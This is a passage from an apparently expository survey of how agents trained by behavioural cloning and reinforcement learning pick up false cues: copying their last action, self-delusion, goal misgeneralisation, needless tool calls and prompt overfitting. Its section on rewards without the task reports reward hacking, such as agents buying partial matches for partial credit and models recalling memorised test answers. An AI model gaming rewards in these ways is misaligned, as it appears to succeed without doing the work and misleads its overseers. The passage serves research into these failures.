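The most common misleading cue is probably the agent's own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame. A clone that repeats the previous action matches the driver in every frame except the one where the driver starts to accelerate, but when the clone controls the car, it never moves off.

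Wen and colleagues expect a clone to copy the expert's previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the clone can work out the previous action from its inputs. They tested this on six simulated robots by training a second network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six cases, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and for Hopper the prediction error was eight times smaller. The more predictable a clone's actions were compared with the expert's, the less reward it tended to earn. Some clones trained to make a robot run never got it moving.

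In a text environment, the history usually contains the agent's past commands word for word, so they are easy to copy. Suppose an expert heats a pot of water by writing "wait" nine times and then "pour water into cup". After the first command, repeating the previous one is correct in eight of the nine remaining steps. An agent that learned to repeat the previous command would wait until it reached the step limit, and its history would soon contain more "wait" commands in a row than any demonstration. Repeating the previous command is less often correct in household tasks, because experts rarely write the same command twice in a row. But a clone could still copy a pattern, such as continuing to go to the next cupboard and open it after finding the object.

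Li and colleagues found that software agents got stuck in loops after on-policy distillation, but their study doesn't show whether copying was the cause. The closest direct measurement comes from bandit problems. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models histories of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model then chose the most frequent button in 96% of cases, even if its reward was low, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning reduced the small model's rate from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repeats, but the rate stayed high after many repeats.

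Schmied and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text. Pretraining alone can't explain it, since the larger model was also pretrained and mostly avoided the habit. They didn't clone these models on demonstrations with repeated actions, so although the result shows that a small language model can have the habit, it doesn't show that cloning an expert produces it.

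Repeated wording can mislead an agent even when its weights don't change. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studied agents that retrieve records of past attempts. In ALFWorld, a heating task brings up past attempts that mention a microwave, and "go to microwave" is also the right command for that task. An agent may therefore go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one. Adding the A-Mem memory system raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on ordinary ALFWorld tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. But on tasks designed to trigger this kind of mistake, the model's rate of misled reasoning rose from 10.6% to 39.5%.

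### An expert who knows where the mug is

Even without a false cue, demonstrations can mislead an agent when the expert uses information the agent can't see. Suppose a mug is in the cabinet in 70% of tasks and in the drawer in 30%. The expert always opens the right one, perhaps by reading the mug's location from the game's code. The agent sees the same closed cabinet and closed drawer every time.

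The cloning loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the expert's frequencies. The clone therefore opens the cabinet 70% of the time and the drawer 30%, whatever is inside. It opens the right one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

| Behaviour | Right on the first try | Finds the mug | Average openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guess at the expert's frequencies, then stop | 58% | 58% | 1 |
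| Always open the cabinet, then stop | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Guess at the expert's frequencies, then try the other | 58% | 100% | 1.42 |
| Open the cabinet, then the drawer if necessary | 70% | 100% | 1.3 |

The last row shows the best an agent can do without information about where the mug is, and no demonstration shows this behaviour. The expert never opens an empty cabinet, so the demonstrations contain no example of what to do after opening one. A pretrained model might try the drawer anyway, because its pretraining text describes people searching for things, but cloning doesn't teach it to.

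DAgger would fill part of this gap. When the agent opens an empty cabinet, the expert tells it to open the drawer, so the agent learns to keep looking. But the expert's advice for the first step still depends on the mug's true location. An agent that samples its commands therefore still guesses, picking the cabinet or the drawer as often as the expert does, and needs 1.42 openings on average. Always choosing the most probable command would fix that here, since the agent would then start with the cabinet.

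An expert with hidden knowledge also has no reason to look for information. If a note on the table gave the mug's location, the expert wouldn't read it, so the clone wouldn't learn to read it. For the same reason, Wang and Jansen rejected demonstrations that went straight to the right number of bananas without reading the sum.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

In the expert's demonstrations, opening the drawer always reveals the mug, so a model can learn to predict the mug's location from the expert's command. But when the model chooses the drawer itself, it is guessing, and the mug is there only 30% of the time. If it treats its own command like the expert's, it will predict with certainty that the mug is in the drawer. It might then write "take mug from drawer", or reasoning that depends on the mug being there, before the environment has shown what the drawer contains.

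Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. They explain it using Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a belief about a hidden fact after an action and a reply from the environment:

new belief ∝ old belief × P(action | fact) × P(reply | fact, action)

The middle factor is correct when an expert who knew the fact chose the action. When the agent chose the action without knowing the fact, the action is an intervention and provides no evidence about the fact, so the middle factor should be dropped and only the reply should change the belief.

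In the mug example, one look inside the drawer corrects the mistake, but the mistake can last if replies are unreliable. Ortega and colleagues calculated what happens in a bandit with five buttons. The best button gives a reward 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which button is best and presses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the agent presses button 3 and gets no reward. This is a third as likely if button 3 is the best (25% instead of 75%), so the agent's belief that it is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But an expert would press button 3 six times as often if it were the best (60% instead of 10%). If the agent treats its own press as evidence, as if an expert had made it, it multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2. Its belief then rises to 33%, and each failed press makes it more confident in the button it just pressed.

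In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show, the deluded agent made most of its 20 presses on a wrong button. When they left out the middle factor, the agent pressed the best button in at least four of the last five presses in every run. Three runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

The agent gets stuck when it treats its own presses as stronger evidence than the replies. In the example above, if replies were right 95% of the time, a failed press would multiply the odds by 6 × 1/19, or about a third, and the agent would move on. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested this over 2,000 presses and found that a small change in the noise could take the clone from matching the expert to repeating its first choice forever. Clones of less accurate experts coped with a wider range of noise,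 because an expert who often errs provides weaker evidence about the best button, so the clone reads less into its own presses. On-policy imitation matched the expert whenever the replies contained any information.

These results are exact calculations of what a perfect clone would do, not measurements of trained networks, so a bigger model or more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. Ortega and colleagues' solution is to have the expert name the right action in histories the agent produced, much as in DAgger. They say that doing this from recordings alone, without assumptions about what the expert knew, is an open problem.

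*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the idea to a model that copies a successful stock trader who has private information. Every trade in the recordings makes a profit, so the model predicts a profit from any trade it makes itself. The same can happen when a language model uses its own earlier text as evidence about facts it can't observe. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations reveal the hidden fact. A household game that reports an empty drawer should therefore cause less lasting delusion than a software task in which a failed test could have several causes.

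### Can a clone learn to experiment?

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent can learn to investigate by copying an expert, even though it never tests anything during training. The expert's recordings must include experiments and their results, and the agent must be able to carry out its own experiments when it is tested.

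The simplest task has five variables, A to E, that influence one another in ways that change with every attempt. The expert sets each variable in turn, observes the effect on the others, and uses the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training data, D never influences E. In the tests it does, and D is either the best variable to set or the one through which the best variable affects E. The clone earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value before.

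The clone had therefore learned to use experimental results that never occurred in training. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in each attempt, it also learned to experiment on the relevant five, including combinations that the training data left out.

For the mug, the equivalent is an expert who doesn't know where it is, and such an expert can be better to clone than one who does. This expert opens the cabinet first, then opens the drawer if the cabinet is empty, which happens in 30% of demonstrations. A thousand demonstrations would contain about 300 examples of opening the drawer after finding the cabinet empty, which an all-knowing expert never does. A clone of this expert finds the mug in 1.3 openings on average, the best possible result. The delusion also disappears, because the expert opens the cabinet first wherever the mug is, so the action provides no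 evidence about the location.

Lampinen and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues', because Lampinen's expert acts on experimental results that the clone can also read. The problem in the bandit arose because the expert acted on information that never appeared in the history.

Explanations can also steer a clone away from a false cue. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the others in shape, colour and texture, so the recordings didn't show which feature mattered. Some clones also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only the shape. When a later test separated the three features, those clones consistently chose the object with the unusual shape, while clones trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unusual texture.

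Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it a prompt with four worked examples of experiments in which one of two features mattered. The model could then work out when a third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Because the examples were in the prompt, this result doesn't show what the model would learn from cloning them.

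The tasks had small, well-defined sets of variables, and the clones in the variable tasks always had new demonstrations to learn from. Lampinen and colleagues say that active training will generally produce more robust strategies.

### Teachers with extra information

When training language models, researchers now often give the teacher information hidden from the student, because it makes the teacher's corrections more accurate. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, measured both the benefit and the danger of this in ALFWorld. The student was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the teacher was GPT-4o, which could see object locations and the best actions. After the student failed a task, the teacher wrote better reasoning and actions for it to copy. The prompt told the teacher to use the hidden information without revealing it, for example by suggesting places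 where mugs are often found.

The first clone solved 65.7% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and one round of corrections raised this to 91.0%. The result depended heavily on how much the teacher relied on information only it could see. Success was 73.1% when the corrections made minimal use of this information. Excessive use reduced success to 5.22%, or about seven of 134 tasks, far below the clone's rate before any corrections. This is the strongest evidence here that an expert's hidden knowledge can severely harm the performance of a language-model agent in a text environment, though it comes from one student model.

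Later work finds similar effects outside text environments. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model continue its own failed attempts at reasoning problems. The model reached the right answer in 37% of cases alone, 77% when it could see a reference solution, and 32% when it saw an unrelated solution, so the gain came from relevant information. But when the teacher sees the solution and the student doesn't, the student can at best learn the average of what the teacher would write across all the possible solutions, which in the mug example is the 70–30 guess.

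*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) studied a model that reads images and text. Its teacher saw an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the picture, which raised the untrained model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 50.6% to 77.2%. Like the clone that never reads the note on the table, the students copied a teacher that had no need to look, and they called tools less often even though they needed to find the close-up themselves.

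Hidden information doesn't always do harm. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), reports that the same information can hurt models trained to reason at length and help ordinary instruction-following ones, and that the effect also depends on the amount of information. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the informed teacher and the uninformed student together as a single model, and reports that this passes on the skills of stronger agents when their actions are known but their reasoning isn't.

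The clearest measured failure in language models that copy demonstrations without such a teacher is still the one in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, where models came to ignore instructions that never changed. The evidence for the brake-light problem, and for cloned agents that copy their last action, comes only from driving, robots and video games. A text version would be easy to run. It would train two clones on the same demonstrations, with the agent's past commands removed from one clone's history, and compare how they act.

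### Is this the same problem as covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that the brake-light problem is only covariate shift. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, the clone could see everything that influenced the expert. Given unlimited demonstrations covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert, it would also get the first braking frame right. With less data or a weaker network, a few errors remain, concentrated in the decisions that matter most. These errors then affect the agent's own inputs, and the errors grow. De Haan and colleagues' results partly support this, since some of the confused clones caught up after many more demonstrations.

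Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden causes do harm even with unlimited data. In the five-button bandit, for example, the expert presses every button now and then, so any sequence of presses and rewards can appear in the demonstrations. The clone fits them perfectly but still gets stuck on the wrong button. This is also covariate shift in Swamy and colleagues' terms, because the agent's early presses differ from the expert's. But more demonstrations, the natural remedy for gaps in the data, would not help.

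Fixing the cues also doesn't stop an agent from drifting. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to walk through mazes with a compass that hidden wind disturbed. Clones that used the compass almost never reached the goal. Clones restricted to reliable inputs achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze of about 300 steps and 71.2% in a large one of about 700. With a humanoid robot that needed over 1,000 steps, they achieved 30.8%, though a humanoid is also harder to control. Tagor and colleagues saw the clones start on the expert's path, wander off and fail to return.

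Noise that the expert can't see can also mislead a clone. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline prices. The expert sets profit margins using knowledge of holidays and events that the data leave out, but changing costs also move the recorded prices without the expert's knowledge. The clone should try to infer the holidays from past prices but ignore the effect of the costs. Shao and colleagues' method does this by using older history, which recent noise can't have affected. They tested it only on continuous control tasks, not on text.

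The brake light and the mug are therefore best treated as different problems, even though both appear when the agent leaves the expert's path. More varied demonstrations can teach a clone to brake for pedestrians, but no number of demonstrations will teach it to search if the expert always knows where the mug is.

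## Which false cues does reward-guided exploration learn?

An agent that learns by exploring can unlearn some cues that mislead a clone, because it tries different actions and sees what they do. If it brakes only when the brake light is on, it never brakes, since the light comes on only after braking, so it crashes and earns little reward. If it opens an empty cabinet, it can open the drawer next and discover that this works.

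Exploration can't separate features that always occur together in training. Suppose an agent has to fetch a key and has time to visit only one of three rooms per attempt. It can read in the opening description which room the key is in, but during training the key is always in the kitchen. The agent tries each room in different attempts and correctly learns that going to the kitchen earns a reward. But "go to the kitchen" and "go to the room with the key" earn the same reward in every attempt, so the agent can't use the reward to tell which rule is right. If the key is later in the study, only the second rule works.

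Only tasks with the key in another room can separate the two rules, so more exploration of the same house wouldn't help. A few such tasks may not be enough. If the key is in the study in 5% of tasks, an agent that always goes to the kitchen still earns 95% of the maximum reward. Once the agent goes to the kitchen in 99% of attempts, at least 92% of GRPO groups of eight on study tasks contain no success (0.99⁸) and so provide no learning signal. A pretrained model can read the description and may follow it at first, but training doesn't favour this over always going to the kitchen.

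### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. The training reward may have been correct, as it was for the key.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies to reach a coin at the far right of each level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin to the middle. The agent still reached the end of the level but typically ignored the coin. Placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to learn to collect it wherever it was.

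*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. The agent had learned through exploration that every extra key led to another reward, which was true in the training mazes, where it could choose whether to pick up a key but couldn't change the ratio of keys to chests.

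When several features always appear together, the agent's goal may depend on which is easiest to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in image-based mazes. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a red cross, the reward doesn't show whether the colour or the shape matters. When the agents then chose between two other objects, shape usually influenced their choice more than colour. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

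Most of these agents trained on one goal and then on another. They remained attracted to features of the first goal, even ones the second goal lacked. If both goals were red, the agent valued red more and learned less about the second goal's shape. The preference for shape probably comes from the image-processing networks and may have no equivalent in a language model. The effect of earlier training could matter more widely, since language-model agents are usually trained in several stages.

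A designer can also choose training tasks that expose a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it helps to favour tasks with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. An agent that always goes to the kitchen has a regret of 0 when the key is there and 1 when it is in the study, so training would concentrate on tasks with the key in the study. Choosing the tasks with the lowest reward is less reliable because it also selects impossible ones, such as a house with no key.

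Choosing tasks by reward variance, which stabilised training in *RAGEN*, could preserve a wrong goal. If the agent ends up in the kitchen on all eight attempts at a task that requires reaching the study, its rewards don't vary, so the filter discards a task that could have corrected it.

### Cues the agent creates itself

Even in a varied environment, an agent can create a false cue by always behaving the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one of their mazes, a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals gives a reward of 1; the other gives -1. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Once it is on either path, its position shows which goal is correct, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. But its position matches the signal only because the agent always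 takes these two paths.

To break the link, the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. As training went on, agents trained with PPO, which learns only from recent attempts, first got better in the icy maze and then worse, while continuing to do well in the ordinary one. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from a store of older attempts, did well in both. But when the store held only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, their performance in the icy maze fell too.

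In another task, the agent collects a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the far end. It always has the key when it nears the door, so it can learn to infer from its position that it has the key. When attempts began near the door, without the key, the PPO agents did much worse. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the problem in the icy maze but not in the corridor.

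Exploration therefore separates true causes from false cues only while it continues. *Breaking Habits* (2025) contrasts this with confounding in imitation learning, where the agent doesn't help create the false correlation. GRPO also learns from the current model's attempts, which can become very similar, so language-model agents may be vulnerable to this too. A household agent might stop checking whether it is holding the pear because it has always been holding it at that point. However, Suau and colleagues tested only small networks in grid worlds. A language model can often read in its history whether it picked something up, which might weaken the effect.

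### Needless searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a language-model agent learns a false cue during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to every factual question but to none of the mathematics problems. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems, where searching is unnecessary.

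The table shows how often the agent searched on problems from DeepMath, the source of its mathematics training problems, and GSM8K, a set of easier word problems it hadn't trained on. The last column shows the effect of a penalty for unnecessary tool calls.

| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue | GSM8K, cue, trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line naming a web index as the source | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
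| A "reference" label | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| An instruction to put the answer in tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

The cue raised the search rate by up to 39.2 percentage points, and by about 20 on average across the six comparisons. Models trained without the cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when it was present, so the habit came from training with it. Someone who checked only the final answers could easily miss the habit. On GSM8K, the agent searched in 40.1% of problems with the web-index line, but its accuracy was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it.

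Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding cues associated with code, such as a notebook header, to the mathematics problems in training. On factual questions, these cues increased Python calls little or no more than they did in models trained without them. The agent also learned much less from the mathematics problems. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

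One explanation is that a cue can trigger only a habit that training has reinforced. Searching led to correct answers on factual questions, so training made the agent more likely to search in prompts that always contained the cue. If Python calls rarely affected whether an answer was correct, training would have reinforced them only weakly.

The meaning of the cue also mattered. In a swapped-cue test, the researchers put the code cues on factual questions and the search cues on mathematics problems. The agent still learned to search, but the code cues raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The search cues did not meaningfully increase Python calls. A pretrained model presumably already associates a web index with searching, so training only has to strengthen that association.

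Yang and colleagues conclude that agents become more vulnerable to such shortcuts as they learn to use a tool. This is plausible, but search was the only tool the agent learned to use well, so the effect of skill can't be separated from the effects of other differences between searching and running code. Training a model until it had also mastered Python would be a better test. The researchers ran each experiment only once, with one model, and didn't train a clone for comparison. A clone of an expert that searched on the same questions might learn the same cue.

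Adding exceptions to the training data greatly reduced the problem. The answer-tag instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when it had appeared only on factual questions in training. The increase was about 12 points when 80% or 90% of the training questions with that cue were factual, and at most about 2 points when 70% or fewer were. Yang and colleagues call this a threshold effect, but they tested these proportions with only one cue.

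They also removed the habit by changing the reward to 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.5 for each tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. Searches on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy mostly held steady or rose. But the reported results for this reward cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it. The method also depends on GPT-5 Nano classifying calls correctly.

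### Learning one prompt format

The layout of the prompt can also become a false cue. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) called this prompt overfitting in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They trained small language models with PPO in BabyAI-Text and in a household game about putting misplaced objects where they belong. Each prompt gave the goal, the possible actions, the observation and the inventory. They wrote this information in four formats: separate lines, the same lines in a different order, sections marked with tags, and ordinary prose.

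After training on the first format alone, Flan-T5 models with 78 and 780 million parameters succeeded in over 90% of household tasks in that format. Their success fell by more than 30% when the household game used the prose format, and by a similar amount when BabyAI-Text used tags. Larger models' success also fell, but by less.

| Model | Separate lines (trained) | Different order | Tags | Prose |
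|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |

Much of what the agents learned carried over between formats. In the household game, the 780-million-parameter model's average success across the four formats rose from 38% before training to 83% after training on one format.

Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the prompts. Prompts describing different situations in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, while prompts describing the same situation in different formats scored only about 0.4 to 0.5. These figures were nearly the same before training, so reinforcement learning neither created nor removed the sensitivity to format.

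Training on all four formats made performance more even across them, but the models didn't match the best results of training on a single format. The researchers therefore tried a contrastive loss, which penalises the model unless it represents the same situation in two formats more similarly than it represents two different situations. During training, the agent acted only on prompts in the first format, while the loss compared all four. On a fifth, unfamiliar format, the three smallest models succeeded in 92%, 86% and 76% of household tasks, compared with 77%, 80% and 66% after ordinary training on all four formats.

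This remedy may not work everywhere. A later paper, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), compared several ways of making four language models less sensitive to wording. A related contrastive method improved overall performance but didn't reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent. Neither did a method that penalises different outputs for different wordings. Resolving conflicts between the weight changes that different wordings would produce helped more, and nearly halved the variation on individual questions when training could change all the weights. The paper used supervised training on ordinary language tasks, so it isn't a replication of the agent experiment.

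Aissi and colleagues didn't train clones, so their results don't show that prompt overfitting is specific to reinforcement learning. In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, cloned models trained on one fixed prompt solved no puzzles when the moves were renamed, so a fixed prompt seems risky for both methods. The agents in Aissi and colleagues' 2024 experiment also chose from a list of commands without writing any reasoning, unlike most current agents.

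### Did BabyAI's lists make agents dependent?

Xi and colleagues found that training their seven-billion-parameter model in BabyAI lowered its WebShop score. BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions, which none of their other four environments does. They concluded that the agent had come to depend on this list and reasoned less well over long tasks, so it struggled to choose valid actions elsewhere.

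An agent that depends on a list should do badly in every environment without one. The table shows average scores before and after BabyAI training. Some of the agents had already trained in another environment.

| Model and earlier training | WebShop | TextCraft | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, none | 15.3 → 28.4 | 14.5 → 16.8 | 13.2 → 4.5 |
| 7B, none | 28.6 → 10.3 | 33.6 → 39.3 | 26.6 → 28.1 |
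| 7B, TextCraft | 38.3 → 23.0 | 80.9 → 74.9 | 31.5 → 22.8 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 34.3 → 25.7 | 36.1 → 39.3 | 92.0 → 85.6 |
| 7B, SearchQA | 47.1 → 44.4 | 35.3 → 25.0 | 16.8 → 14.1 |
| 7B, WebShop | 86.5 → 86.4 | 40.8 → 49.3 | 24.1 → 25.5 |

The larger model probably did get worse at WebShop, since its score there also fell substantially when BabyAI training followed TextCraft or ALFWorld. But dependence on a list explains the rest of the table poorly. Without earlier training, the larger model improved in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which have no lists, and the smaller one improved in WebShop. It is also odd that the problem would be worst in WebShop, where the agent can read the available buttons on the page. The smaller model's fall in ALFWorld fits the explanation better, but many other differences between BabyAI and ALFWorld could have caused it.

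A student experiment at Stanford University tested this directly by training the three-billion-parameter model in BabyAI twice, once with the list and once without. Both agents improved by about the same amount in BabyAI, and removing the list afterwards hurt them about equally. Neither did better in ALFWorld than the untrained model, and adding a list there didn't help. These results don't support the idea of dependence, but they don't rule it out for the larger model. The experiment didn't include WebShop, and the untrained model succeeded in only about 1% of ALFWorld games, so there was almost no room for performance to fall.

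BabyAI also differs from WebShop in its tasks and rewards. For example, BabyAI's reward favours short attempts, which might teach an agent to act on the first plausible object instead of comparing products. Training with and without the speed bonus could test this guess.

### Rewards without the task

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an agent earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted. More varied situations may not help, because the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal from a limited set of situations.

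WebShop's partial credit shows how this can happen. Suppose that six of eight attempts quickly buy a product that meets three of four requirements, and the other two keep checking products until they run out of steps. The quick purchases earn 0.75 each and the careful attempts earn 0. GRPO gives each quick purchase an advantage of +0.58 and each careful attempt −1.73. Training makes the wrong purchases more likely, although no attempt completed the task. With a reward only for full success, all eight attempts would earn 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the group. Partial credit gives a weak agent something to learn from, but it can also train the agent to buy a partial match instead of continuing to search.

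In a mild case from the text-based bandit problems of *When Greedy Wins*, the agent rewarded for matching the exploration strategy UCB earned most of that reward with a formula that gave too little weight to uncertainty. It still played well on average, but it hadn't learned the intended strategy.

Wang and Jansen's arithmetic game allows another shortcut, since an agent can win by going straight to the 24 bananas without reading the problem. A reward for winning would reinforce such an attempt as much as one in which the agent read the problem.

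Language models can also recall a memorised answer instead of working it out. Earlier studies found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math models' scores on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or deliberately incorrect. Such rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something it had already learned. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that on some tests the model was retrieving memorised answers.

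The researchers tracked the seven-billion-parameter model as it trained on incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, a test that had probably leaked into its pretraining data, the model assigned increasing probability to the correct answers but decreasing probability to the full text of the questions and answers. Better mathematical ability alone would not obviously explain that decrease. The researchers didn't find this pattern on LiveMathBench, a test chosen to be free of leaks. Scores there rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, perhaps because it had learned to lay out its solutions better.

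Yan and colleagues then traced the retrieval to particular layers of the network. They could raise or lower the model's performance on the leaked questions by strengthening or weakening the signals of certain neurons in those layers. Llama and OLMo models showed no sign of having memorised the tests, but Qwen3-8B did.

These were mathematics problems answered in a single response, not tasks in a text environment. But the same difficulty arises wherever the reward depends only on the final answer, because a recalled answer gets the same reward as one the model worked out. A search agent that remembers the answer to a test question can look as if it has learned to search. Questions written after the model's pretraining would rule out this kind of recall.

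## What is gained by combining the two?

Behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning can complement each other, because an agent can learn at least one way to earn a reward from demonstrations and find out by exploring what happens when it does something else. Most developers start with cloning and then let the agent explore. An agent can also explore first and copy the successes it finds, or try its own actions along an expert's path.

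### Cloning first

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, starting either from the original model or from a version already trained to imitate demonstrations. The table shows success rates after GRPO.

| Model | WebShop, GRPO only | WebShop, cloning then GRPO | ALFWorld, GRPO only | ALFWorld, cloning then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.9% | 82.0% | 78.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 84.4% | 77.6% | 91.4% |
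| Llama 8B | 0.8% | 80.5% | 83.6% | 93.8% |

Demonstrations mattered most in WebShop, where the two Llama models had a success rate of zero before training. GRPO alone barely helped them, presumably because almost no group of rollouts contained a success. In ALFWorld, the models already solved 9 to 25% of tasks before training, and the warm start still added 10 to 14 points. Cloning without GRPO reached 42 to 52% in WebShop and 78 to 81% in ALFWorld, so the combination beat either method alone in every case.

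Reinforcement learning can sometimes work even when the model starts with a success rate near zero. Liu and colleagues raised the same Llama 8B model's success rate in WebShop from near zero to 34.4% with 20 steps of GRPO. Both studies used the same training software, so the difference in results may come from the prompts or from a few early rollouts that succeeded by chance.

A warm start can also use very few demonstrations. In *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025) had GPT-2, an old model with 355 million parameters, clone 42 ALFWorld demonstrations, about 1% of those available. It then solved 48% of tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones. After cloning the successes from 4,000 of its own attempts, it solved 76% and 68%.

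Cloning before reward-guided exploration may help little on tasks unlike those demonstrated. Lei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in ScienceWorld with and without first cloning 200 successful attempts by a stronger model. Cloning first raised the final success rate from 51.0% to 65.0% on familiar kinds of task, but only from 48.3% to 51.8% on unfamiliar ones.

### What a warm start protects

Liu and colleagues also measured how a warm start affects the loss of existing abilities during later training. The table compares their models A and B, described earlier. Only B had a cloning stage. The table shows how much each model's success rate changed, relative to its starting value, after GRPO training in another environment.

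| Trained in | Tested in | In the cloning data? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −56.4% | −11.2% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −20.5% | −8.7% |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | −55.8% | −20.4% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −58.1% | −22.4% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +12.0% | −30.5% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +2.4% | −36.2% |

Model B lost much less in environments that its cloning data covered, and on WebShop this can't be because it had copied a better agent. Expert demonstrations of ScienceWorld made up 83% of the recorded steps. The rest, 13% from ALFWorld and 4% from WebShop, came from model A's own attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Model A completed only about a third of its WebShop tasks, so most of the WebShop attempts that model B copied were probably failures.

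Liu and colleagues conclude that mere exposure to an environment during cloning can make a model's knowledge of it more durable. The ScienceWorld demonstrations might instead have taught general habits that helped in every environment. Repeating the cloning stage without the 4% from WebShop would distinguish between the two explanations.

The Sokoban percentages are less certain than they look, because a little luck in model B's 128 starting attempts would exaggerate its later fall. But its final scores, which are more reliable, were also about four points below model A's. Cloning alone hadn't lowered the Sokoban score, so any harm appeared only during the later reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues advise making the cloning data as broad as possible when the final use is unknown.

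### Exploring first

When nobody can supply demonstrations, a search program may be able to find them. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues, 2020) adapted Go-Explore, a method that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best route to each.

1. Choose a promising situation from the archive.
2. Return to it by using the fact that the game always responds to the same commands in the same way.
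3. Try random commands from there.
4. Save any new situation, and replace an old route if the new one scores higher or is equally good but shorter.

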